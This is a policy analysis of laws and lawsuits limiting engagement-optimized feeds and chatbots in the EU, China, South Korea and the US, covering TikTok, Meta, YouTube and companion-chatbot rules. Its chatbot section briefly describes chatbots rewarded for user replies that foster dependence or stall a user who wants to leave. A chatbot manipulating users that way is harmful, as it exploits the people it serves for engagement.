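AI companies now face a legal problem similar to the broadcasters'. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

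The broadcasters' case gives some support to both positions. Under Greene's reasoning, a court would not excuse an agreement to restrict competition even if it made the public safer, which is a reason to want a waiver. But the settlement left each broadcaster free to restrain itself and all of them free to lobby together for a legal limit. If the AI companies only called publicly for a slowdown, their conduct looks more like lobbying than like the broadcasters' code, which an office enforced. The subscribers would have to show an agreement behind the statements.

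In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The suit and the proposed waiver concern how fast companies develop AI, not how strongly they optimize chatbots to keep people talking. An agreement to limit engagement could raise the same legal question as the code, because it might also restrict the supply of advertising. If Meta, TikTok and YouTube agreed to stop recommending videos after midnight, people would see fewer ads and advertisers would probably pay more for each one.

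The published accounts of ranking changes at YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and of OpenAI's chatbot launches, describe no agreement between competitors to limit engagement optimization. Most cover one company's decisions, so they could have missed such an agreement. It would be harder to enforce than the broadcasters' code, because the association could count minutes in a station's log, whereas a platform can change the weights in its ranking formula without outsiders noticing. Rivals could more easily check a limit on something visible, such as the number of notifications an app sends.

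## The European Union's rules on recommender systems

A law can bind rivals without creating an antitrust problem, and it can let a regulator inspect ranking formulas that companies hide from one another. The European Parliament and Council adopted such a law, the *Digital Services Act*, in 2022. Some of its duties apply to online platforms in general, and stricter ones apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the stricter duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

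Four articles deal with recommender systems:

| Article | What a platform must do | Who must do it | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Publish the main criteria behind its recommendations, and make any choice of feed easy to reach | Online platforms, except small firms | Nothing the recommender does |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Very large platforms | The data, for people who pick that version |
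| 34 | Assess risks every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them | Very large platforms | Nothing directly |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | Very large platforms | Potentially any part of the optimization scope |

A platform can comply with Article 27 by telling users that it ranks videos mainly by predicted viewing time, and it can continue to rank them that way. It must explain why some criteria matter more than others, but it can keep the weights secret, even though the weights can determine which post comes first.

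In EU law, profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's interests or behavior. A feed without profiling could show the newest posts from accounts a person follows or, as TikTok's version does, whatever is popular in her country. A feed of popular videos can still favor those that hold the average viewer longest, so Article 38 limits the data a recommender can use but not its objective.

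In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform, or at least the duty to offer recommendations without profiling. The court dismissed the case.

### A choice of feed and a default feed

The best evidence on how a different feed affects people's use is still the 2020 experiment that gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* The participants were heavy users. On Facebook, those with the normal feed spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed cut their time by about 21% (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79). On Instagram the figures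 were 107% and 84%, a cut of about 11%.

People with the chronological feed on Instagram spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. A platform that switched to such a feed when its rivals did not would therefore lose some of its users' time to them, which is a reason for it to resist the change unless they have to make it too.

Article 38 applies to all the big platforms, but it only requires them to offer a choice. If 2% of Facebook's users chose a feed that cut their time by 21%, total time would fall by about 0.4%. If the same feed were the default and 80% of users kept it, total time would fall by about 17%. The 2% and 80% are invented, and people who seek out a different feed may react to it differently from a random group. The 21% dates from 2020, when Facebook's feed still came mostly from accounts people had chosen, so removing recommendations might reduce time on Facebook by more today.

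Platforms have published little about how many people choose the unprofiled feed, and even good figures on take-up would not show what effect that choice has. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that in its risk report TikTok measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, not by what they do.

How a platform presents the choice also matters. Apple's tracking rule makes an app ask each user for permission to track them, whereas a platform can satisfy Article 38 with a setting that few people ever see. EDPB (2025), the guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, advises platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards the profiled one. It also says that a platform shouldn't keep collecting data for profiling while someone uses the unprofiled feed. Otherwise, if that person switched back after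 a month, the recommender could use data collected during that month.

### Meta's disappearing setting

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram didn't keep people's choice of a feed without profiling. The apps went back to the profiled feed when people closed them or moved to another section, so people had to make the choice again each time.

On October 2, 2025, a judge at the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to remember the choice and make it easy to reach from the home screen and the Reels section. The judge considered the reset a prohibited "dark pattern," a design that distorts people's decisions, and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day Meta failed to comply, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal and that the Commission and EU regulators, not national courts, should decide such questions.

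The recitals of the *Digital Services Act* partly support Meta. They give the Commission exclusive power to enforce the additional duties of very large platforms, including the one in Article 38, but they also preserve the rules under which consumers can sue in their own country. The ruling came from summary proceedings, which are quick and provisional, and it covered only users in the Netherlands.

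The judgment required users' choice of a non-profiled feed to persist, but left the profiled feed as the default for everyone else. In March 2026, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that includes Bits of Freedom, brought a similar complaint about YouTube to the Belgian regulator. *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) alleges breaches of Article 38, the rule that a choice of feed must be easy to reach, and the ban on dark patterns.

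### Paying people to watch

The duty to assess risks before a launch had an early test in April 2024. TikTok had just released TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app whose rewards programme gave adults points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or TikTok's own coins.

TikTok paid users for viewing, which partly avoided the problem of attracting accounts that join only for the money. If a user watches for an extra half-hour and sees 20 ads worth a cent each, TikTok can give her 5 cents' worth of points and keep the other 15.

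On April 17 the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment for the programme, and TikTok missed the deadline. On April 22 the Commission opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards while it investigated. It was worried about addiction, especially among children, because it doubted TikTok could keep them out. TikTok itself suspended the programme two days later.

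On August 5 the Commission made TikTok's promises legally binding. TikTok had to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently and could not launch another that got around the commitment. The case ended after 105 days without a decision on whether TikTok had broken the law.

This is the clearest example of the Act ending a practice, but it did so at only one firm. The commitment doesn't stop Instagram or YouTube from paying viewers in points, or TikTok from doing so outside the EU. Another very large platform would have to assess the risks first, and would know how quickly the Commission acted against TikTok. That may well deter the others, but it's hard to tell, because a company that had been deterred would behave the same way as one that never wanted to pay its viewers.

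The commitment removed a payment that TikTok had added on top of the feed, but it too left the recommender free to choose videos as before.

### Autoplay and infinite scroll

In 2026 the Commission turned to the feeds themselves. So far it has issued preliminary findings, its provisional view that a company has broken the law. The company can examine the evidence and reply, or offer commitments, as TikTok did over its rewards. The Commission can impose a fine only in a final decision, which the company can challenge in court.

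Three of these findings concern how feeds hold people's attention:

| | TikTok's design, February | Meta's design, July | TikTok's "For You" feed, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Commission objects to | Infinite scroll, autoplay and a highly personalized recommender | Infinite scroll and autoplay on Facebook and Instagram | Long runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness and body image |
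| What it wants | A change to the app's basic design | Both features off by default | Recommendations based on what people say they want instead of how long they watch |
| Largest possible fine | 6% of turnover, perhaps $11 billion | 6% of turnover, about $12 billion | 6% of turnover |

A fourth finding, against TikTok in July, concerned the protection of minors.

*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the Commission's February theory that TikTok keeps rewarding people with new videos until they scroll on "autopilot." TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them by every available means. It already had screen-time limits, but Isola told Stokel-Walker that the Commission evidently considered them insufficient. The $11 billion estimate assumes that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reached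 the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

The July finding also uses the idea of an autopilot. *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission thinks Meta did too little to reduce the risks to users' mental health. The Commission then made a more specific demand of Meta than it had of TikTok. According to *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026), Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default or face a fine based on its 2025 turnover of roughly $201 billion.

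Changing the default would go further than Article 38, because it would reach people who never open the settings. It would still leave most of the optimization scope unchanged. With infinite scroll off, Instagram's recommender could pick the same videos in the same order using the same score, but the user would have to ask for more at the end of each page.

### How a feed narrows

In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Martin (2026) reports that officials described the November finding as the first time an EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends.

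A simplified feed shows how fast this could go. Say that 5% of the videos it shows a teenager are about sadness, and that she watches each of these for twice as long as any other video. Each night the system sets the next day's share of sad videos equal to their share of her viewing time that day. If *s* is today's share, then

tomorrow's share = 2*s* / (1 + *s*)

The share rises from 5% to 10%, 17%, 30%, 46% and then 63% on the fifth day, although she hasn't searched for anything or pressed a button. If she resets the feed, the share drops to 5%, but the same rule brings it back to 63% five days later.

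This would explain why, in the Commission's view, refreshing the "For You" feed helps only briefly. The Commission also found that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while, and that dispersion, TikTok's main safeguard, is ineffective. Dispersion is meant to break up runs of similar videos. In the simplified feed, a limit of one sad video in ten would hold the share at 10% however long she watched, so dispersion could work if the limit were low enough. Isola notes that TikTok doesn't state in its risk report how much repetition it allows.

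The report's evidence is weak in another way. TikTok rated the remaining risk from what it calls online engagement as "Medium," based partly on the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows. As Isola points out, the number of removals can't show whether someone is about to see a fifth permitted video on the same theme. The same rating also covers repeated exposure, extended use and social comparison, so readers can't tell from it how serious TikTok thought each risk was.

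TikTok has had the means to collect better evidence. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that TikTok had made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but had withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. A 16-year-old in that group took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing such a group with other users would show whether the changes shortened the runs of similar videos. But the comparison would also mean knowingly leaving millions of people without the changes, a drawback that an ordinary test of a new ranking formula seldom has.

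The Commission studied around 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and it obtained internal TikTok documents. It deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. But it is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which makes the findings hard for outsiders to check. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate." It is also easier to prove that a feed narrows than that it makes people unwell, since someone may linger on sad videos because they already feel low.

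### Viewing time as a goal and as a clue

The changes TikTok would have to make depend on which use of viewing time the Commission objects to. A recommender can try to increase viewing time, or it can use viewing time to predict what people would say they want, as YouTube does when it predicts survey answers. If the Commission objects only to the first use, TikTok would need a new objective but could keep its data. If it objects to both, TikTok would have to rely on the few preferences people state, and its recommendations would probably get much worse.

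Ranking by stated preferences has its own problems. In the audit of Twitter, choosing tweets by what people said they wanted mostly removed tweets from the other political side. The approach looks more promising for videos about sadness and body image, because a teenager can linger on a video without wanting twenty more.

The Commission has already proposed a version of this rule for children. Its KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026 along with age limits, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok case directly inspired this provision. Read literally, the word "solely" would allow a score that gave 95% of its weight to viewing time and 5% to a survey.

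### One firm at a time

Instagram and YouTube copied the format of TikTok's feed. Officials acknowledged that other platforms also push people into rabbit holes and said they were looking beyond TikTok. Isola argues that the finding already matters to other very large platforms, because Articles 34 and 35 require them to examine what users are shown after a first video and whether their safeguards interrupt that sequence.

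The Act limits all platforms, but the Commission enforces it against one company at a time. If TikTok had to give up ranking by viewing time in 2027 and Instagram didn't, some of TikTok's users would probably move to Reels, just as people with a chronological Instagram feed spent more time on TikTok. This gives TikTok a reason to delay and its rivals a reason to wait and see. Isola told Stokel-Walker that earlier cases had taken a year or more after the preliminary findings.

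A company can also confine a change to Europe. Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies at Curtin University, thinks that uneven regulation will almost inevitably produce different versions of the same platform, and that TikTok's American version has already split off. Isola is less sure that Europe will end up with a separate product, because US states have also sued TikTok over addictive design.

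### The proposed off switch

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the law would apply 12 months after entering into force and would let the Commission impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases.

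Article 17 of the proposal covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and certain interactions with AI. Companies would have to let people turn these features off. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the test as whether the company designed a feature to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably foresee that it would.

Consumer law normally deals with purchases, but people don't buy anything when they scroll through a free feed. The proposal would cover this use by treating the decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this as a clarification of existing law. A design that unfairly keeps someone online could then be illegal even if they spend no money. The proposal also prohibits interface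 designs that undermine its digital rules, so a switch that kept turning itself back on would presumably be a breach.

The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default for everyone. It rejected the idea partly because of the disruption to business models and consumers' experience, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing controls that annoy people until politicians weaken the rules. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. Respondents chose to take part, and the figure excludes those who opposed EU action, so it is weak evidence of what Europeans in general want.

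Agustin Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation was more positive about the proposal, calling it a "much-needed tool to give consumers back control" of their time and money (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). It would apply to any business that sells to EU consumers, including smaller video apps and chatbot companies that the strictest parts of the Digital Services Act don't cover. Large platforms would therefore have less reason to complain that only they had to offer the switch.

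The two laws could still treat rivals differently. In July the Commission told Meta to turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, but four months later it proposed only an off switch for the whole market. The legal reason is that Article 35 ties a platform's duties to the risks of its own service. If both measures take effect, Facebook and Instagram might have to start with the features off while a smaller competitor starts with them on. The competitor's users could turn off autoplay, but its recommender could still rank videos by how long those users were likely to watch.

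## Limits for minors in China, South Korea and the United States

The European Union's main rules on feeds cover adults as well as children. South Korea, China and some American states have also written rules that apply only to minors. Some of these limit when or how long a child can use a service, while others limit what the service's software may optimize for or which data it may use. In the United States, young users and their families have also sued platforms for damages over addictive design.

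### Gaming hours

In November 2011 South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. Game companies checked ages against national registration numbers, and some children got around the ban by using a parent's number. The ban applied to PC games but not to mobile ones, which grew popular over the next decade.

Two evaluations found little effect. Choi and colleagues (2018) used national surveys of adolescents from 2011 to 2015, which also included students too old for the ban. They found that daily internet use fell by a few minutes in 2012 but then rose again, with no meaningful long-term effect on internet addiction or sleep. Lee, Kim and Hong (2017) estimated that sleep increased by only about a minute and a half. A few children could still have benefited much more than the average. For example, if 3% of children had been playing after midnight and each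 then slept 50 minutes longer, the average would rise by 1.5 minutes.

The government announced in August 2021 that it would abolish the ban. Microsoft had just made the game Minecraft adults-only in South Korea, apparently because that was easier than locking out younger players at night. Parents can still ask game companies to limit their own child's hours.

China set much stricter limits. From November 2019, people under 18 could play online games for 90 minutes on an ordinary day and three hours on a public holiday, but never between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 China cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. This lowered the maximum for an ordinary week from 10.5 hours to 3.

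Zendle and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, studied more than 7 billion hours of play recorded before and after the 2019 rule. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. After the rule, accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week. The researchers had decided in advance to disregard any change smaller than a doubling, so they reported no meaningful increase or decrease. Their check of the 2021 rule gave a similar result.

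However, the data didn't include players' ages, so the study could not measure whether minors played less. It also could not determine whether each game company enforced the limit. Tencent, China's largest game company, had players' registered ages and reported that minors' share of the time spent on its games in China fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later.

Both results could be right. If minors made up 6% of heavy players in Zendle and colleagues' data and all of them stopped, heavy play would fall by only 6%, and a modest rise in heavy play among adults would hide it. But Tencent counts a child playing on a grandparent's account as an adult, so its figures probably overstate the drop in minors' play. Tencent has used face scans to catch such children, so some adults have to prove who they are before they can play.

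These limits reduced the time children could spend on a game, but did not restrict what its software could optimize for or what data it could use. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a curfew can also lead companies to make their services less addictive. None of these studies tested that prediction, because they measured players' behavior rather than how companies designed the games.

### China's rules for recommendation algorithms

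In March 2022 China began to regulate the recommender itself. Its rules prohibit algorithms that lead users, including adults, into addiction or excessive spending. Companies must let users switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, or switch off algorithmic recommendations altogether. They must also let users delete the labels, such as "football fan," used to choose their content.

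The ban on addictive models restricts what a system may optimize for, while the off switch and the deletion of labels restrict the data it may use. On paper, these rules go further than Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires only a version without profiling. But they don't define addiction or limit how much weight a score may give to viewing time, so a company could keep its formula and argue that its users are enthusiastic rather than addicted.

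The rules also require companies to promote "mainstream" values. A recommender that follows them has less freedom to pursue engagement and must also serve the government's aims.

Companies whose services can influence public opinion have to register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In August 2022 it published a first list of 30, including algorithms from Douyin (TikTok's Chinese sister app), the shopping site Taobao and the delivery company Meituan. The maximum fine for most breaches is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which is small for companies this large, so the regulator's power to suspend a service matters more.

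Much of the enforcement has come through campaigns in which companies inspect their own systems and correct problems. One that began in November 2024 targeted addictive recommendations and "information cocoons," feeds that keep showing a person more of the same. The European Commission has made a similar complaint about TikTok. But outsiders can't tell from an algorithm's registration or a company's internal inspection whether the algorithm's objective changed. To show whether it did, the company would have to publish its scoring weights or compare users under the old and new systems.

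### Chatbots that act like people

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional relationships with users. Several provisions concern the same choices that Chai and OpenAI made when they trained chatbots on users' reactions:

- A company may not make addiction, dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal.
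- It needs separate consent before it can train a model on a user's conversations.
- It may not obstruct a user who wants to leave.
- After two hours of continuous use, it must remind the user to take a break.

The draft would limit a chatbot's objective, data and actions, for adults as well as children. If a regulator considered it an obstruction, the chatbot in the invented example could no longer reply "Before you go, I have a secret to tell you" to a user going to bed. The ban on certain goals would be harder to enforce, because rewarding a chatbot for getting users to reply, as Chai did, can encourage dependence without anyone intending it. Minors would also need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship.

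California's SB 243, the first major American law on companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026 and requires much less. Companies must tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and tell them to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

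An earlier version of SB 243 would also have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and chatbots that encourage more use. Legislators removed that provision, which came closest to limiting what companies can optimize chatbots for. The law still bars chatbots from some actions, such as sending explicit images to a child, but companies can reward a chatbot for every reply it gets from a teenager or an adult. The states suing OpenAI rely on general consumer protection law, which could apply to such rewards if a court finds them unfair.

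### Feeds that can't use a child's data

California and New York instead restrict personalized feeds on social media. As the federal judge Edward Davila (2026) explains in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, California's SB 976, passed in 2024, defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the person viewing them or their device. The law makes exceptions for search results, private messages and posts from creators the user has asked to see. A platform may not show an addictive feed to someone it knows is under 18 unless a parent consents.

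Platforms must also let parents limit their child's time on a personalized feed, with a default limit of one hour a day. From January 1, 2027, platforms will have to assess users' ages under state regulations, so they will no longer be excused for not knowing that a user is a minor.

The law limits the data a feed can use about a minor but doesn't change what the feed is designed to maximize. Suppose a 15-year-old would watch a chess lesson for four minutes and a dance clip for 30 seconds, while the average user would watch the lesson for 20 seconds and the clip for a minute. A personalized feed puts the lesson first. A feed ranked by average viewing time, which the definition seems to allow, puts the clip first. She may spend less time on the second feed, but only because it predicts her viewing less accurately.

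New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act similarly requires parental consent before a platform can show a minor a personalized feed or send notifications about it overnight. The state's final rules came out on July 28, 2026, and take effect on January 25, 2027, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. They cover services that get at least 20% of their user activity from such feeds, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026). A rival just below that threshold could keep personalizing minors' feeds without parental consent.

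Adults in New York will keep their feeds but will have to show that they are adults. PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules* (2026) lists government ID, images or video, and checks based on an email address and phone number as ways to do this. According to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), the state doesn't require a particular technology but judges methods by their accuracy and privacy, among other things. Even if a check mistook only 2% of ten million adults for minors, 200,000 of them would lose their usual feed until they proved their age another way.

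In September 2026 California added a stricter law, AB 1709, for children under 16. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it covers infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations. *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (The Dispute Index, 2026) notes that children can still have accounts without these features, but that platforms must otherwise delete their accounts and data. Only the restriction on recommendations would directly affect how platforms rank content.

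| | California SB 976 | New York SAFE for Kids Act | California AB 1709 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | Under 18 | Under 18 | Under 16 |
| Main restriction | Personalized feeds | Personalized feeds and overnight notifications | Recommendations, autoplay and infinite scroll |
| Can a parent allow it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect on adults | Age assessment from 2027 | Age checks from January 25, 2027 | Age checks |
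| Status in early December 2026 | Courts have let the state enforce the feed rules; appeal under way | Not yet in force; under challenge | Not yet in force; under challenge |

These laws bind rival platforms at the same time, unlike the EU's findings against single companies. If TikTok can't personalize a child's feed in California, neither can Instagram or YouTube, so they can't use personalization to attract the child. Where parents can consent, however, platforms may compete for that consent, and a parent who allows only one app to personalize its feed gives that app an advantage.

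### Is a personalized feed speech?

The companies argue that choosing what to show is expression, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated platforms' decisions to remove or demote posts under their own rules as expression. The Court did not decide whether the same applies to a feed that responds only to how users behave.

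NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, first challenged SB 976 as a whole. In September 2025, a federal appeals court largely upheld California's right to enforce the law in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025). The court blocked a rule on displaying like counts to minors, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025). It held that because each platform's feed works differently, each company would have to argue separately that its own feed was expressive.

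Meta, Google and TikTok did so, and Davila refused to block the feed rules on August 5, 2026. He separated each recommender into two parts. The first applies the platform's written standards, such as a ban on hate speech, and can express a view. The second ranks posts by the person's predicted reactions. Davila reasoned that this ranking doesn't express the platform's view, calling the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests."

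The mirror comparison is imperfect because people at the company choose the weights that help decide which post comes first. Davila answers that choosing to maximize engagement doesn't by itself convey a message, even if a person makes the choice. His division also works better for a ban on nudity than for a rule like YouTube's penalty for borderline videos, which puts a human judgment into the ranking.

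If higher courts accept this reasoning, a company that leaves more of its ranking to a learning system could weaken its claim to free speech protection. That would give the company a legal reason to keep people involved in ranking, whereas competition for users doesn't obviously give it a reason to do so.

The companies also argued that the law violates young users' right to receive information. Davila replied that teenagers can still search for the same posts. But YouTube has 20 billion videos, and search is little help to someone who doesn't know what to look for. In September the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, and two other groups argued in a brief to the appeals court that teenagers have their own right to receive recommended posts (Mackey, 2026, *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*).

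Davila's ruling was preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could change the outcome. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that later in August he refused to suspend the feed rules during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm. The state was still defending the rules before the appeals court in October, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

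The newer laws face similar legal challenges. Google, Meta and TikTok sued over AB 1709 on November 4. Meta argues that the law makes the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech," as Lecher reports, and Google says it overrides parents' choices. TikTok says it would have to redesign its service for younger users, which suggests that the law would require more than changing a setting.

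NetChoice sued New York later that month, also on free-speech grounds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) reports that the group wants a judge to block the rules on feeds and overnight alerts before they start in January. Davila's decision doesn't bind a court in New York.

### Damages for addictive design

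Another federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Lawyers for young users have therefore argued that the harm comes from features the companies designed, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The first of these cases to reach a jury was the Los Angeles trial at which YouTube's Cristos Goodrow testified. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled with the plaintiff beforehand.

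On March 25, 2026, a jury decided that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). In the case, brought by a 20-year-old woman, the jury found both companies negligent and concluded that they had failed to warn of the dangers. Good Morning America reported that ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question.

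| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The jury added punitive damages because it found that both companies had acted with malice, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. Both companies disagreed with the verdict. Google's spokesman called YouTube "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site" in a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). A jury in a separate trial in New Mexico had just ordered Meta to pay $375 million.

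At its 2026 rate, Meta earns $4.2 million from advertising in about nine minutes, but thousands of similar suits are pending. If Meta lost 3,000 of them at $4.2 million each, it would owe $12.6 billion, a fifth of its quarterly advertising revenue. In the earlier account of when a firm widens a system's scope, this would raise *c*, the cost the firm bears whatever its rivals do. The expected cost depends on how many cases the companies would lose, and one jury's verdict is weak evidence of that.

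Later rulings have been mixed. In June the trial judge denied the companies' requests for a new trial (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). Meta then appealed (ABC News, 2026, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*). In August a federal appeals court rejected another Meta appeal, this one in a large group of similar cases. It said that Section 230 can be a defense to liability but doesn't make a company immune from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). In November, however, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against several platforms (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

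The Los Angeles verdict did not limit the objectives, actions or data of either company's recommender, because the jury could award money but not order a redesign. The companies can decide how to reduce the risk of losing again. They could stop rewarding their recommenders for long sessions by adults as well as children, since the same software often serves both. They could also add a warning, which would address the finding that they failed to warn users but leave the feed unchanged.
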